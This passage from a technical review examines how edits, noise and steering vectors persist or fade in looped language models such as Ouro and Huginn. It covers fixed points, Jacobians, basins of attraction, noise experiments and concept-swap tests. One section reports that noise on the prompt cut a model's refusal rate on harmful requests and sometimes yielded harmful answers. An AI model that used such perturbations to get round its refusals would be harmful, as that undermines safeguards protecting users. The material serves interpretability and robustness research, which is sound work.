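Adding $v$ to the state before every pass similarly amounts to running a different map, $F(h + v)$, whose fixed point lies about $J(I-J)^{-1}v$ away from the original one. If the experimenter instead adds $v$ at a layer inside each pass, and the rest of the pass acts on the edit as a matrix $B$, the displacement is $(I-J)^{-1}Bv$. The state stays displaced while the edit continues and returns once it stops. A one-shot edit changes neither the map nor its fixed points.

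The inverse matrix $(I-J)^{-1}$ comes from work on training. In *Deep Equilibrium Models*, Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019) computed a network's fixed point directly with a root-finding algorithm. The result doesn't depend on the starting guess or the path the algorithm takes, as long as it finds the same root. To train the network, they needed to know how the fixed point moves when the weights or the input change, and their formula for this contains the same inverse.

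Newer models often approximate the inverse $(I - J)^{-1}$. *Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) trains a language model that first proposes an output and then refines it to a fixed point. The paper replaces the inverse with the identity matrix when computing gradients, which makes training take much less compute. This approximation would be a poor choice for predicting the effect of a sustained edit, because at $J = 0.9$ the true factor is 10 and the approximation gives 1. The model also uses the proposal both as the starting state and as an input to every refinement step. The theory predicts that a small edit to the starting copy will fade, while the same edit to the copy used at every step will shift the result.

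Carry loops have no $e$ to restore the prompt. Anil and colleagues call a loop path independent if it ends in the same behaviour from every starting state, and they point out that such a loop would lose the prompt altogether without re-supplied input. Labovich adds that, for almost all weights and under a mild technical assumption, a carry loop's fixed points are isolated, so the prompt can affect which fixed point the loop reaches but can't move that point smoothly.

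If a carry loop gives different answers to different prompts, it must have several resting states or produce its answer before it settles. Either way, some differences between states must survive until the output. An edit that reproduces one of those differences, such as a patch from another prompt, should also survive. Carry loops should therefore be more sensitive to one-shot edits than re-read loops are, and the results of the noise tests by Olszowiec and colleagues are consistent with this.

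### Large edits can change where the loop ends up

The Jacobian describes the loop's behaviour only near one fixed point. A loop can have several fixed points, each with a basin of attraction, which is the set of states that repeated passes bring to that point. If an edit leaves the state in its original basin, later passes return it to the same fixed point and the effect fades. The effect lasts if the edit moves the state into another basin.

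The one-number loop $h \to \tanh(2h)$ has stable fixed points near 0.96 and −0.96, and an unstable one at 0 that separates their basins. At the upper fixed point the slope is about 0.17, so the linear theory predicts that any edit will vanish within a few passes. Subtracting 0.5 from the state at that point leaves 0.46, and the next passes give 0.72, 0.90 and 0.95, so the loop undoes the edit. Subtracting 1.2 instead leaves −0.24, and the next passes give −0.45, −0.72 and −0.89, so the state settles near −0.96 and does not return to 0.96.

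Repeating the subtraction before every pass lowers the amount needed to flip this loop from just over 0.96 to about 0.27, the strength at which the upper fixed point disappears. Subtracting 0.5 before every pass, for example, gives 0.72, 0.42, −0.16 and −0.87 after the first four passes. The third subtraction takes the state across zero, and from then on it would stay negative even if the subtractions stopped. The linear formula instead predicts a small permanent shift of about −0.1.

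Clamping the state at 0.46 before every pass gives 0.72 after every pass, however long the clamp lasts, and the state climbs back to 0.96 on release. Repeatedly adding −0.5 from the same starting point makes the same first change but flips the loop permanently.

Trained networks can have several basins for the same input. Anil and colleagues tested for this by running a network to its fixed point on one input, then running it again on the same input from the fixed point of a different input. In patching terms, this replaces the whole state while the network keeps receiving the same input. Their score is the average cosine similarity between the two end states, and a score of 1 means the starting state did not change the direction of the end state. They also searched for the most damaging starting states, with no limit on how far these could be from the normal one.

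| Task and network | Score from ordinary restarts | Accuracy from normal start | Accuracy from worst start found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, path independent | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Mazes, path dependent | 0.32 | 87% | 0% |
| Running parity of a bit string, path independent | 0.99 | 100% | 100% |
| Running parity of a bit string, path dependent | 0.62 | 67% | 0% |

The path-dependent maze network solved most mazes from its usual start, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the other basins. Anil and colleagues made networks more path independent by starting half the training examples from random noise, or by varying the number of passes during training. Huginn's training randomized both the starting state and the number of passes, which is a reason to expect wide basins. However, Labovich notes that stability at a fixed point gives no information about the size of its basin.

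Path independence doesn't guarantee an unchanged output either, because the end behaviour shared by all starting states may be a cycle. Suppose a loop alternates between states A and B, and an edit turns A into B. The loop then continues the same cycle one step ahead. If the model stops after a fixed number of passes, it outputs B where it would have output A.

### Disturbances can grow before they fade

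Even a tiny edit near a stable fixed point can behave in a way that the spectral radius does not suggest. Take

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 4 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues are 0.5, the value for which a one-number edit shrank to 0.004 in eight passes. But each pass also adds four times the second coordinate to the first. Multiplying $J$ by itself $n$ times gives

$$J^n = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5^n & 4n\,(0.5)^{n-1} \\ 0 & 0.5^n \end{pmatrix}.$$

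A disturbance of $(0, 1)$ becomes $(4, 0.5)$ after one pass and $(4, 0.25)$ after two. Its length is about 3 after three passes, 2 after four and 0.25 after eight. It eventually fades, as the eigenvalues imply, but after eight passes it is still 64 times as large as in the one-number loop. A four-pass model like Ouro would stop while the disturbance was twice its original size. Adding the same disturbance on all eight passes brings the first coordinate to 15.7.

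The operator norm is the greatest factor by which one pass can lengthen any disturbance, which the spectral radius does not measure. Here the norm is about 4.06. An operator norm below 1 guarantees that every small disturbance shrinks on the next pass, while a spectral radius below 1 guarantees only that it shrinks eventually. The two are equal for a single number and for matrices with perpendicular eigenvectors, but the norm is generally larger.

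Buehlmaier (2026), in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, measured the spectral radius and operator norm in loops modelled on Parcae, which had random weights and were at most 256 coordinates wide. When each pass retained 30 per cent of the previous state directly, the spectral radius averaged 0.84 and the operator norm 1.88. In a larger set of runs with 90 per cent retention, all 285 loops that settled had a spectral radius below 1 and an operator norm above 1, so temporary growth was possible in every one. Training could change these figures in either direction.

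Growth in the edit after one pass therefore doesn't show that the loop is unstable. An early edit can also do harm even when the spectral radius is 0.5. When the number of passes is small, calculating $J^n v$ for the actual edit is better than relying on the eigenvalues.

### Which assumptions do real models break?

The formulas assume small edits, but steering vectors are often large because a small push may leave the output unchanged. The $\tanh$ loop shows how quickly the linear prediction can fail. One check is to halve the edit and see whether the effect at the output also halves. This would expose strong curvature, though it can't rule out a basin boundary just beyond the tested size.

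They also treat one token position alone, whereas attention carries disturbances from earlier tokens to later ones. Buehlmaier proves that the long-run rate still depends only on the eigenvalues of each token's own block of the Jacobian. A token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so with the tokens in order, the Jacobian of the full sequence has only zeros above its diagonal blocks, and its eigenvalues are exactly those of the blocks.

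Attention can still produce temporary growth. In the two-coordinate example, the second coordinate could belong to an earlier token and the first to a later token that attends to it. The 4 would then be the strength of the attention link, and an edit to the earlier token would have most of its effect at the later one. In Buehlmaier's small loops, the links between tokens made up about 20 per cent of the block's operator norm, and most of the potential for temporary growth was within single tokens. The balance may differ in a large trained model.

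The most serious problem is the assumption of a settled state. Away from a fixed point the Jacobian changes from pass to pass, and a one-shot edit leaves

$$\delta_T \approx J_T\, J_{T-1} \cdots J_s\, v,$$

where $J_t$ is the Jacobian at the state entering pass $t$. Take a one-number loop with factors 1.5, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.5 on its four passes. A unit edit before pass 1 leaves 0.72, compared with 0.48, 0.40 and 0.50 for edits before passes 2, 3 and 4. The earliest edit has the largest effect, although the last two passes both shrink disturbances. With a constant factor below 1, the latest edit would always win.

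Buehlmaier trained a small loop whose Jacobian at the fixed point differed from its Jacobian at the states where the model gave its answers. The model had to relay a symbol across six positions in eight passes, and it did so with perfect accuracy. Accuracy fell to 42 per cent at ten passes and was at chance from twelve passes on. The Jacobian's spectral radius was about 0.72 at the fixed point, but after the eighth pass, when the model gave its answers, it was 1.24 for one input and 1.66 for another. A Jacobian taken at the fixed point would therefore have described a stable state from which the model could no longer answer.

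Olszowiec and colleagues counted a token in the released models as settled if its last steps were less than a quarter as long as its first ones, a looser condition than having reached a fixed point. By this measure, 98 to 100 per cent of tokens settled in the re-read loops and 93 to 96 per cent in the larger base Ouro. Only 10 to 19 per cent settled in the smaller base Ouro, even with six passes. For most tokens in that model, no single $J$ describes the loop, and predicting what happens to an edit requires the Jacobian of every later pass.

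## In trained models, do disturbances fade, persist or grow?

The state usually settles in trained re-read loops, and even very strong noise in the starting state does little lasting harm to the answers. Some carry loops settle and others don't, and strong noise in their starting state destroys the answer. Researchers got these results by tracking the state of undisturbed loops and by adding random noise before the first pass. Neither method directly measures what happens to an edit made halfway through the loop.

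### What an undisturbed run reveals about edits

A loop's own movement can serve as a test disturbance. Let $\Delta_t = h_{t+1} - h_t$ be the step that the state takes on one pass. The next step is

$$\Delta_{t+1} = F(h_{t+1}) - F(h_t) \approx J_t\,\Delta_t,$$

so a pass acts on the previous step just as it would act on a small edit of the same size and direction. If the steps shrink by 40 per cent per pass, such an edit would too. Near a fixed point, the ratio of successive steps usually approaches the spectral radius, because the slowest-fading part of the movement outlasts the rest.

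Logan (2026), in *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, measured these steps in a re-read loop with 57 million parameters, trained with about eight passes on average. The average step length was 24.7 on the second pass, 7.85 on the fourth, 0.90 on the eighth and 0.030 on the sixteenth. Each step was therefore about 0.56 times as long as the one before it early on, and 0.68 times as long towards the end. If a small edit shrank to 0.6 of its size on each pass, an edit made with eight passes left would end at about 2 per cent of its original size.

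Individual tokens differ from the average. Logan counted a token as still moving if its predicted distribution changed by more than a small threshold from one pass to the next. The median token stopped moving by about pass six, but 10 per cent were still moving at pass eight and 0.1 per cent at pass sixteen. Spaces stopped earliest on average and words latest, so an edit at "Italy" may well outlast the same edit at a space. All these figures come from a single training run.

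Shrinking steps are evidence only about small edits, mainly those along directions in which the loop itself moves the state. A large edit can still push the state into another basin of attraction.

### Which models settle?

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four models for 128 passes on 256 GSM8K questions. They measured the distance between each layer's output on each pass and its output on pass 128. This distance quickly fell close to zero in Huginn, a 770-million-parameter Parcae, and a Llama that other researchers had converted from an ordinary language model into a re-read loop. The smaller Ouro's outputs kept drifting.

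In the models that settled, each layer had its own fixed point. Suppose a pass consists of layers $B_1, \dots, B_k$ and maps the state $x$ to itself. Then applying layers 2 to $k$ and then layer 1 to $B_1(x)$ gives $B_1(x)$ again. The same argument works for every layer, so the activations follow the same closed path on every pass.

Small edits fade at the same long-run rate wherever in the block they enter, because the Jacobian of a full trip through the block has the same eigenvalues whichever layer the trip starts from. Once a run has settled, copying layer 3's output from pass 20 to pass 21 changes almost nothing, but replacing layer 4's output with it could cause a large disturbance.

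A few tokens never reach a fixed point. Geiping and colleagues had already seen some of Huginn's states circle or slide steadily in one direction. Blayney and colleagues found this behaviour in about 0.02 per cent of Huginn's tokens on GSM8K, and in 0.14 per cent when a long description of the assistant's character preceded the question.

Olszowiec and colleagues instead compared step lengths within a run. They counted a token as settled if its average step in the last third of the run was less than a quarter as long as in the first third. Nearly all tokens settled in the re-read loops and the larger base Ouro, but few did in the smaller one. Every token also settled in LoopUS, although it is a carry loop. LoopUS has a built-in gate that smooths the change from pass to pass.

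These results don't conflict over Ouro, because Blayney and colleagues' four-model comparison used the smaller version, which mostly failed the other test as well. But a model could pass one test and fail the other, because steps can shrink without the state ever converging. For example, a state could move in a straight line with steps of length 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Its fifth step is a fifth as long as its first, so it would count as settled in a six-pass run. Yet over the rest of a 128-pass run it would travel another 3.1 units, more than the 2.3 it had already covered. The smaller Ouro may behave somewhat like this, because Blayney and colleagues found that its steps also shrink to a low level even though its state keeps drifting.

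The quarter-length criterion is also stricter for short runs. Olszowiec and colleagues ran Ouro for six passes, which gives five steps, so each "third" contained a single step. If steps shrink by a constant factor, that factor must be below 0.71 per pass for a token in Ouro to qualify, but only below 0.87 in Huginn's sixteen-pass runs. The smaller Ouro's last step was about half as long as its first, a factor of about 0.84 per pass. At that rate it would have met the criterion over sixteen passes, so run length explains some of its contrast with Huginn.

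Ouro's size effect is similarly complicated because one pass of the larger model contains twice as many layers. The developers made that model by duplicating the smaller one's 24 layers and training further. If one of its passes were equivalent to two passes of the smaller model, its last step would be about a quarter as long as its first, instead of half. The measured ratio was 15 per cent or less, so the extra layers probably explain only part of the difference.

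A model's prediction can change during a run even if its state settles. Huginn's most likely next token changed 1.4 to 1.7 times per token over the sixteen passes, far more often than in any other model. Shrinking steps also don't make the passes interchangeable. In *Looped Latent Attention*, O'Neill and Reid (2026) found that the keys and values in both Ouro and Huginn move towards their final-pass versions in ever smaller steps, with the values lagging behind the keys. When they made the smaller Ouro use only its final-pass keys and values on all four passes, its GSM8K score fell from 0.794 to zero.

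That result is hard to reconcile with the test by Ouro's developers that Kirin reported, in which keeping only the last pass's entries barely affected performance. The two teams may have handled the prompt, or the token currently being processed, differently. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, it is risky to assume that a patch from Ouro's fourth pass is harmless on its second.

### Why re-read loops settle

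Re-supplying the input helps stabilise a loop, but how the input enters the loop also matters. Blayney and colleagues built twelve-layer loops with random weights and several arrangements of normalisation, then ran each with and without re-supplied input. None was stable without it, but most settled with it. Because the loops were untrained, the architecture alone must have caused the difference.

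A simplified equation suggests why. Blayney and colleagues write one pass as

$$h_{t+1} = A h_t + B e + R(h_t, e),$$

where $A$ and $B$ are matrices and $R$ contains everything nonlinear. An ordinary transformer layer adds an update to its input and keeps the input itself, so in a plain carry loop $A$ is the identity matrix. The direct path then passes on every disturbance in full, and only the nonlinear part can remove it. A re-read loop that mixes the old state with $e$ through a learned matrix replaces this identity with something that can shrink the state.

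With standard random starting weights and a wide state, the spectral radius of $A$ is below 1 before training. Blayney and colleagues found it still below 1 in the trained models they examined, at 0.48 in the retrofitted Llama, 0.45 in a retrofitted TinyLlama and 0.52 in a retrofitted OLMo-2. At those values the direct path loses about half of a disturbance on each pass. They measured 0.24 for Huginn, but Huginn also normalises its running state, so the simplified equation doesn't describe it properly.

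Labovich compared two ways of re-reading the input. One design mixed the input into the state itself, while the other let it affect only the updates and passed the old state through unchanged. In sudoku models without normalisation of the running state, the first design could converge to a fixed point, but the second never did. Feeding the prompt back in therefore doesn't guarantee that edits fade, because the loop also has to discard some of its old state.

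Normalisation is another way to shrink disturbances, and Labovich's earlier comparison of Jacobians with and without the final normalisation showed how strong the effect can be. The best model with such normalisation also beat the best one without it by 13 percentage points on sudoku and 4.5 on chess.

Not every kind of normalisation has this effect. In the pre-norm design, the running state of a carry loop can grow without limit. Blayney and colleagues point out that such a loop appears to settle if one measures only the state's direction, because each update becomes tiny compared with the accumulated state. They also found that Ouro's arrangement was unstable with random weights, even when they re-supplied the input. Ouro's layers normalise each update before adding it, so an update can't fade by getting shorter.

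But training can overcome that obstacle. Logan's model normalises its updates inside each layer in the same way, yet its state converges. Each training step started from a random state, ran a random number of passes with the input re-supplied, and applied the loss only after the last pass. A model trained this way can't rely on a particular start or on stopping at a particular pass, so a stable end state is a natural solution.

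Logan also trained a smaller control model on exactly four passes, the number Ouro's developers used in training. Its prediction loss was 1.97 at four passes, 2.50 at sixteen and 6.01 at one. A model of the same size trained with random pass counts had a loss between 1.88 and 1.89 at four, eight and sixteen passes. The control's output therefore kept changing after the fourth pass, and its predictions got worse. Logan didn't report the control's state, so these results don't prove that the state failed to settle.

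The number of training passes may also affect how quickly edits fade. Logan's models stopped improving at about the average number of passes used in training, which was four for the smaller model and eight for the larger. If the state settles after about the same number of passes, an edit should fade faster per pass in a model trained with eight passes than in Huginn, which was trained with about 32. Results from two small models are only weak evidence for this.

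In the most direct causal test, Blayney and colleagues trained 140-million-parameter versions of Parcae in which a single number $\rho$, set to values from 0.25 to 1, replaced the matrix $A$. All the models re-read their input and were trained with random pass counts of at most sixteen. With $\rho = 1$, the state kept growing and predictions worsened beyond the trained range, while with $\rho = 0.25$ both stayed steady up to 128 passes. So re-reading the input and randomising the pass count were not enough to stabilise a loop that carried its old state forward in full.

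### What happens when noise enters before the first pass?

Olszowiec and colleagues ran the broadest disturbance experiment so far. It covered eight models: LoopUS, Parcae, Huginn, Rec-OLMo, and both sizes of Ouro in a base version and a "Thinking" version, which writes out its reasoning. They added random noise to the tensor $u$ that starts the loop:

$$\tilde u = u + \alpha\, \lVert u \rVert\, \frac{\eta}{\lVert \eta \rVert}.$$

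Here $\eta$ is Gaussian noise with no preferred direction, and $\alpha$ is the length of the added noise relative to $u$. The tensor $u$ holds the prompt in the carry loops and the random starting state in the re-read loops.

The experiment used 100 prompts from each of seven sets, including harmful requests, creative requests, trivia and multiple-choice questions. For each prompt, each model generated one clean answer, plus three noisy answers at every noise strength. Strengths began at 0.25 for the carry loops and ran from 4 to 50 for the re-read loops. Each model always output its most likely next token, so sampling could not cause any differences. Simple text rules identified refusals, broken text and answers that stayed on topic.

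The paper's main text describes noise at the last prompt position only, but the formal definition in its appendix covers every prompt position. The models' answers fit the appendix definition much better. When asked about making "a racist statement on social media", the larger Ouro at $\alpha = 2$ misread a word in the middle of the prompt and gave advice on posting in Urdu. If only the last position had been noisy, later tokens could still have attended to the intact word. Noise at a single position also would not easily explain why the carry loops lost the whole subject of the prompt at $\alpha = 4$.

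So the experiment probably disturbed the entire prompt at once, a much larger intervention than patching one token. The formula also scales the noise to the norm of the whole tensor, so each token receives noise of roughly the same absolute size. That noise is larger relative to a short token vector than to a long one.

The table shows how closely noisy answers matched clean ones on the safety-related prompts, measured by word overlap from 0 to 1.

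| Model | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 2$ | $\alpha = 4$ | $\alpha = 50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.04 or less | not tested |
| Ouro-2.6B | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.00 | not tested |
| LoopUS | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Parcae | not tested | not tested | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Huginn | not tested | not tested | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Rec-OLMo | not tested | not tested | 0.78 | 0.77 |

An answer with low overlap can still be good. At $\alpha = 1$ the Ouro models reworded their answers but mostly stayed fluent and on topic. Asked which Virginia town is home to the CIA, the smaller Ouro gave its clean answer, Langley, word for word. At $\alpha = 2$ it still named Langley but added "not in Massachusetts", and at $\alpha = 4$ the answer broke down. LoopUS was more fragile. Its answers held up to about $\alpha = 0.5$, and 71 per cent were broken at $\alpha = 2$.

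At twice the norm, the carry loops often misread the request while still writing normal sentences. The larger Ouro turned a question about manufacturing an accident into one about manufacturing an audit. The smaller base Ouro's refusal rate on safety-related requests fell from 73 to 25 per cent. Olszowiec and colleagues read the 73 answers in which an on-topic reply had replaced a refusal. Only 12 of these followed the harmful request, while 24 answered a harmless request that the model had misread or invented, and 25 began reasoning without reaching a conclusion.

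The Thinking models changed in the opposite direction. At $\alpha = 2$, they dropped most of their written reasoning and refused more often, usually in one sentence. More noise did not always do more damage. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the larger Ouro gave a harmful answer to one request for a guide to spreading fake news, but at $\alpha = 1$ it refused.

With noise at four times the norm, every carry loop lost the prompt, which Olszowiec and colleagues call "prompt amnesia". Some answers were repeated symbols. Others were fluent but unrelated to the prompt, such as Python code or solutions to mathematics problems, so the noise had left much of the model's ability to write intact.

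A disturbed loop can settle confidently into a state that has nothing to do with the prompt. With noise at $\alpha = 4$ or more, the Ouro models gave their top token an average probability of 0.88 to 0.94, up from about 0.8 in clean runs, and fixed on that token earlier. LoopUS still met the settling criterion at $\alpha = 4$, even though 89 per cent of its answers were broken. The noise also shifted the exit gates, but not in the same direction in every model.

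The re-read loops kept nearly the same rates of broken and on-topic answers even at fifty times the norm, although individual answers changed. At the two highest strengths, 14 of the 90 answers that Huginn refused in clean runs were no longer refusals, while 15 of the other 1,260 became refusals. Parcae showed the clearest decline. Its share of broken answers rose from 52 per cent in clean runs to 59 per cent at $\alpha = 50$. The clean rate was already high because Parcae is a base model without instruction training and often repeats itself.

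### Did both kinds of loop suffer the same damage?

The contrast is real, but in Ouro and LoopUS the noise corrupted the only copy of the prompt, while in the loops that re-read the prompt it left the encoded prompt $e$ intact. There it only replaced one random starting state with another, usually with a much larger norm. These models had already learned in training to reach an answer from random starting states, and Olszowiec and colleagues say that robustness is expected from such training.

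Huginn's overlap scores support this interpretation. Noise at fifty times the norm changed its answers no more than noise at four times the norm. If leftover noise were still distorting the answers, the larger noise should have changed them more. More likely, a new starting state changes a few close choices between words, and the texts diverge from there. Huginn's overlap was above 0.8 on trivia questions, which leave little room for different wording.

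The architecture can also explain how a re-read loop removes so much noise. Huginn's layers rescale the running state, which removes most of the extra length during the first pass. Rec-OLMo doesn't do this, but its matrix $A$ can shrink the noise instead. In the similar OLMo-2 model that Blayney and colleagues measured, $A$ had a spectral radius of 0.52. If the direct path shrank the noise at exactly that rate, noise of fifty times the starting norm would fall below the starting norm after six of the sixteen passes. Parcae was the only re-read loop whose overlap fell clearly as the noise grew, and its eight passes may not have been quite enough to remove the noise.

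A fairer comparison would damage the prompt in both kinds of loop, by adding noise to $e$ in Huginn as well as to the embeddings in Ouro. Wang and Reid's input swaps suggest that Huginn would not be robust to noise in $e$. Researchers could also add noise to the state between two passes in both kinds of model. According to the mathematics, Huginn would recover if enough passes remained, but researchers can't find out how many it needs by adding noise before the first pass.

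Random noise is also a poor guide to the effect of steering. In a state with 2,048 coordinates, noise as long as the state typically moves it along any one direction by only about $1/\sqrt{2048}$, or 2 per cent, of its length. A steering vector of the same length moves the state by that full length along the chosen direction. Ouro's tolerance of noise at $\alpha = 1$ therefore doesn't imply that it would tolerate an equally long edit along a meaningful direction.

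### Why the growth ratios don't measure contraction

Olszowiec and colleagues also tracked the distance between noisy and clean states through the loop. For each pass, they averaged this distance over all generated tokens, then divided it by the average after the first pass. A ratio above 1 should mean that the loop enlarges the difference, and a ratio below 1 should mean that the loop shrinks it. They report these ratios for one set of harmful requests.

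| Model | Passes run | Tokens settled in clean runs | Distance after last pass ÷ distance after first |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoopUS | 20 | 100% | 9–10 |
| Ouro-1.4B | 6 | 10–19% | 1.05–1.09 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 6 | 93–96% | 0.96–1.02 |
| Parcae | 8 | 100% | 0.97–0.98 |
| Huginn | 16 | 98–99% | 0.93–0.97 |
| Rec-OLMo | 16 | 100% | 0.71–0.91 |

Huginn's figure can't be the rate at which it removes noise. Even if a small disturbance shrank to 0.87 of its size on each pass, the slowest constant rate that would count as settling, it would be down to about an eighth of its size over the fifteen passes after the first, but the measured distance shrank by at most 7 per cent.

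One reason is that the ratio starts after the first pass, so it misses whatever the first pass removed. The larger problem is that the noisy and clean runs soon generate different text, so the distance then compares the states of different words in different contexts. A re-read loop should bring those states to different fixed points, however strongly it contracts.

The distance between two runs with different inputs can grow even when the loop shrinks every disturbance to its state, so it can be a misleading measure of whether disturbances grow. For example, the one-number loop $h \to 0.5h + e$ halves any disturbance to $h$ on each pass. Suppose one run receives $e = 1$ and another $e = 2$, both starting from 0. After one pass the states are 1 and 2, so they differ by 1. After two passes they are 1.5 and 3, and they eventually settle at 2 and 4, twice as far apart as after the first pass.

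Ouro-2.6B's ratio of about 1 has the same weakness. It comes from noise of four to twelve times the norm, at which the model wrote unrelated text from almost the first token. The ratio shows only that the states of two unrelated texts stay about equally far apart from pass to pass, so it is not evidence that a small edit in Ouro persists at full size.

LoopUS's ninefold to tenfold growth is harder to dismiss, because its state vector also became 4 to 7 times as long as in clean runs at $\alpha = 8$. But the distance grew almost linearly, whereas a loop that multiplied every disturbance by a constant factor above 1 would make it grow faster and faster. A steady disturbance added on every pass fits better. The damaged prompt could be the source, because generated tokens attend to it on each pass. The noise would then act like a sustained edit, even though the researchers added it only once.

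The best evidence about small disturbances in carry loops comes from the start of the answer, before the texts diverge. At $\alpha = 0.25$, the state at the first generated token differed from the clean one by 5 to 12 per cent of its length. Doubling the noise roughly doubled the difference, to between 11 and 22 per cent, as the linear theory predicts for small edits. These figures are averages over all the passes, so they don't show whether the difference grew or shrank within the loop.

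Such small differences rarely changed the first word. At $\alpha = 0.25$, the noisy and clean runs agreed on it for 92 to 98 per cent of prompts in the Ouro models and 99.6 per cent in LoopUS. By the hundredth token, agreement had fallen to between 26 and 48 per cent in Ouro and to 9 per cent in LoopUS. Most of that divergence built up as each changed word altered the context for the next. An experimenter studying what the loop does to an edit should therefore compare states at the first generated token, or force both runs to read the same text.

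## Is it better to edit once or on every pass?

Wang and Reid ran the most direct test so far. In Ouro, swapping one concept for another worked best when the edit covered every remaining pass. In Huginn, a swap during the last passes alone had the full effect, and adding earlier edits made no difference. Huginn also receives its input again on every pass. Replacing that input changed the answer every time, because every remaining pass received the new input.

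These tests change the state partway through the loop, along directions that represent particular words, so they are much closer to steering in practice than the noise experiments are.

### How a concept swap works

Wang and Reid took their tests from Gurnee and colleagues' study of an ordinary transformer. They ran the tests on the larger Ouro, on Huginn at 16 passes, and on Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer with 64 layers.

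Each edit uses the word directions described earlier. For a word with vector $u$ in the output head, the direction is the normalised $J^\top u$, where $J$ is the averaged Jacobian between the edited layer and a later target state. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), $J$ also includes the effect of an edit at one token on all later tokens.

Averaging over prompts keeps what they have in common. If an edit pushes the target one way on one prompt and another way on the next, the two responses largely cancel. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) splits $J$ into separate channels, each with an input direction $v_i$, an output direction $u_i$ and a strength $\sigma_i$. The word's direction, before normalisation, is then

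$$J^\top u = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(u_i\cdot u)\,v_i.$$

A channel contributes a lot if the average response through it is strong and its output points towards the word.

Most of the average response cancels over long distances, so Wang and Reid gave each pass of Ouro its own directions, aimed at the end of that pass. For Huginn, they aimed directions at the ends of passes 4, 8 and 12 and at the final output. Each set of Huginn directions gave reliable readings only in the one or two passes before its target, a stretch they call a window.

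Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of the country shaped like a boot. The model has to get from the boot to Italy and from Italy to Rome. The experimenter moves whatever the state contains along the "Italy" direction $d_s$ over to the "Japan" direction $d_t$. A simple version of this edit is

$$h \leftarrow h + (h\cdot d_s)(d_t - d_s).$$

The trial succeeds if the answer becomes Tokyo. Since the edit uses only the directions for the two countries, success suggests that the model computes the capital from the country represented in its state.

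If the two directions overlap, the swap is incomplete. After the simple version of the edit, the state keeps a share $c = d_s\cdot d_t$ of its original "Italy" component, where $c$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, and its "Japan" component rises by only $1-c$ times the original "Italy" component. The average similarity between Ouro's directions was 0.36 for different countries and 0.67 for different months, so about a third of the original component would remain after a country swap and about two thirds after a month swap.

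### In Ouro, three edited passes beat one

Wang and Reid ran 192 swaps, 48 each for countries, months, animals and numbers. They edited 17 middle layers at every token position. None of the swaps edited the first pass. In the boot riddle, at least, "Italy" was not yet readable on that pass.

| Passes edited in Ouro | Answers flipped, of 192 | Countries | Months | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 73 (38%) | 33 | 16 | 24 |
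| 2 only | 40 (21%) | 31 | 0 | 9 |
| 3 only | 29% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| 4 only | 48 (25%) | 30 | 12 | 6 |
| 2, 3 and 4 at double strength | 14 (7%) | 10 | 0 | 4 |

Qwen reached 42 per cent when the edit covered its middle layers, close to the 40 per cent in the original study. Editing all three passes therefore made Ouro about as easy to steer as an ordinary transformer ten times its size.

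The benefit of repeating the edit varied widely by category, which the averages don't show. For countries, editing one pass worked almost as well as editing three. Nearly all the benefit came from months and animals, where the repeated edit flipped 40 answers, compared with 9 for pass two alone and 18 for pass four alone. Number swaps never worked in either looped model. Overlap between directions may help explain why months and numbers were harder to edit, but the animal directions overlapped about as little as the country directions, and animal swaps still needed the repeated edit.

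Making the edit stronger did not make up for poor timing. Doubling the strength on all three passes cut the success rate from 38 to 7 per cent. Wang and Reid didn't report a double-strength edit on a single pass, so a stronger single edit might still close part of the gap. They also didn't report edits on two passes, such as the third and fourth.

The advantage of editing on all three passes over editing on pass three alone is also less certain than the others. The 95 per cent intervals overlap, at 31 to 45 per cent for all three passes and 23 to 36 per cent for pass three. Comparing the conditions trial by trial would be more sensitive, since they all used the same swaps.

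Such a comparison could also test a simpler explanation of the benefit. Each swap may work on one particular pass, which editing all three passes always includes. The totals are consistent with this explanation, because the single-pass successes add up to more than 73. If many answers flipped only when all three passes were edited, the repetition itself must matter.

### Early edits are undone, late edits come too late

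The strongest evidence that repetition matters comes from how possible answers rank at the end of each pass. Ouro's training lets the output head read the state after every pass, so Wang and Reid could track the original answer and the new one directly. Without an edit, the original answer had a median rank of 1 by the end of pass two.

Editing only pass two had an initial effect even in trials where the swap eventually failed, but later passes undid it. In those trials, the new answer reached a median rank of 7 at the end of pass two. By the end of pass four it had fallen to 44, and the original answer was back at rank 1.

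No later pass could undo edits made on pass four, so these edits failed for a different reason. The original answer was already at rank 1 when the pass began, and in the failed trials the edit raised the new answer only to a median rank of 11. Changing "Italy" to "Japan" at this stage leaves "Rome" in the state, and little computation remains to replace it.

An edit on pass three is partly affected by both problems, which is consistent with its intermediate result. When the sustained edit succeeded, it lowered the original answer to a median rank of 294 by the end of pass four.

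Ouro receives its prompt only once, so later passes must rebuild the original answer from something still in the state, probably the rest of the prompt. Removing "Italy" from the state leaves the words about a country shaped like a boot, and another pass through the same layers can produce "Italy" again from those words. The noise experiments disturbed the entire prompt, which may be why Ouro could not recover from strong noise but often recovers from a narrow edit.

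Wang and Reid also checked whether the concept itself carries over from one pass to the next. In the boot riddle, "Italy" was readable in the middle layers of both pass two and pass three. But when they used the averaged Jacobian to move the pass-two state forward, the "Italy" component was only about a tenth of its actual pass-three value, while the state as a whole kept 27 to 46 per cent of its size.

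They conclude that each pass turns its result into a form the output head can read, and the next pass derives the concept again. The averaged map alone can't prove this, because the model could carry "Italy" across nonlinearly or in a way that varies between prompts. The failed pass-two swaps are better evidence, because the new answer would have kept its position if pass three had copied the conclusion of pass two.

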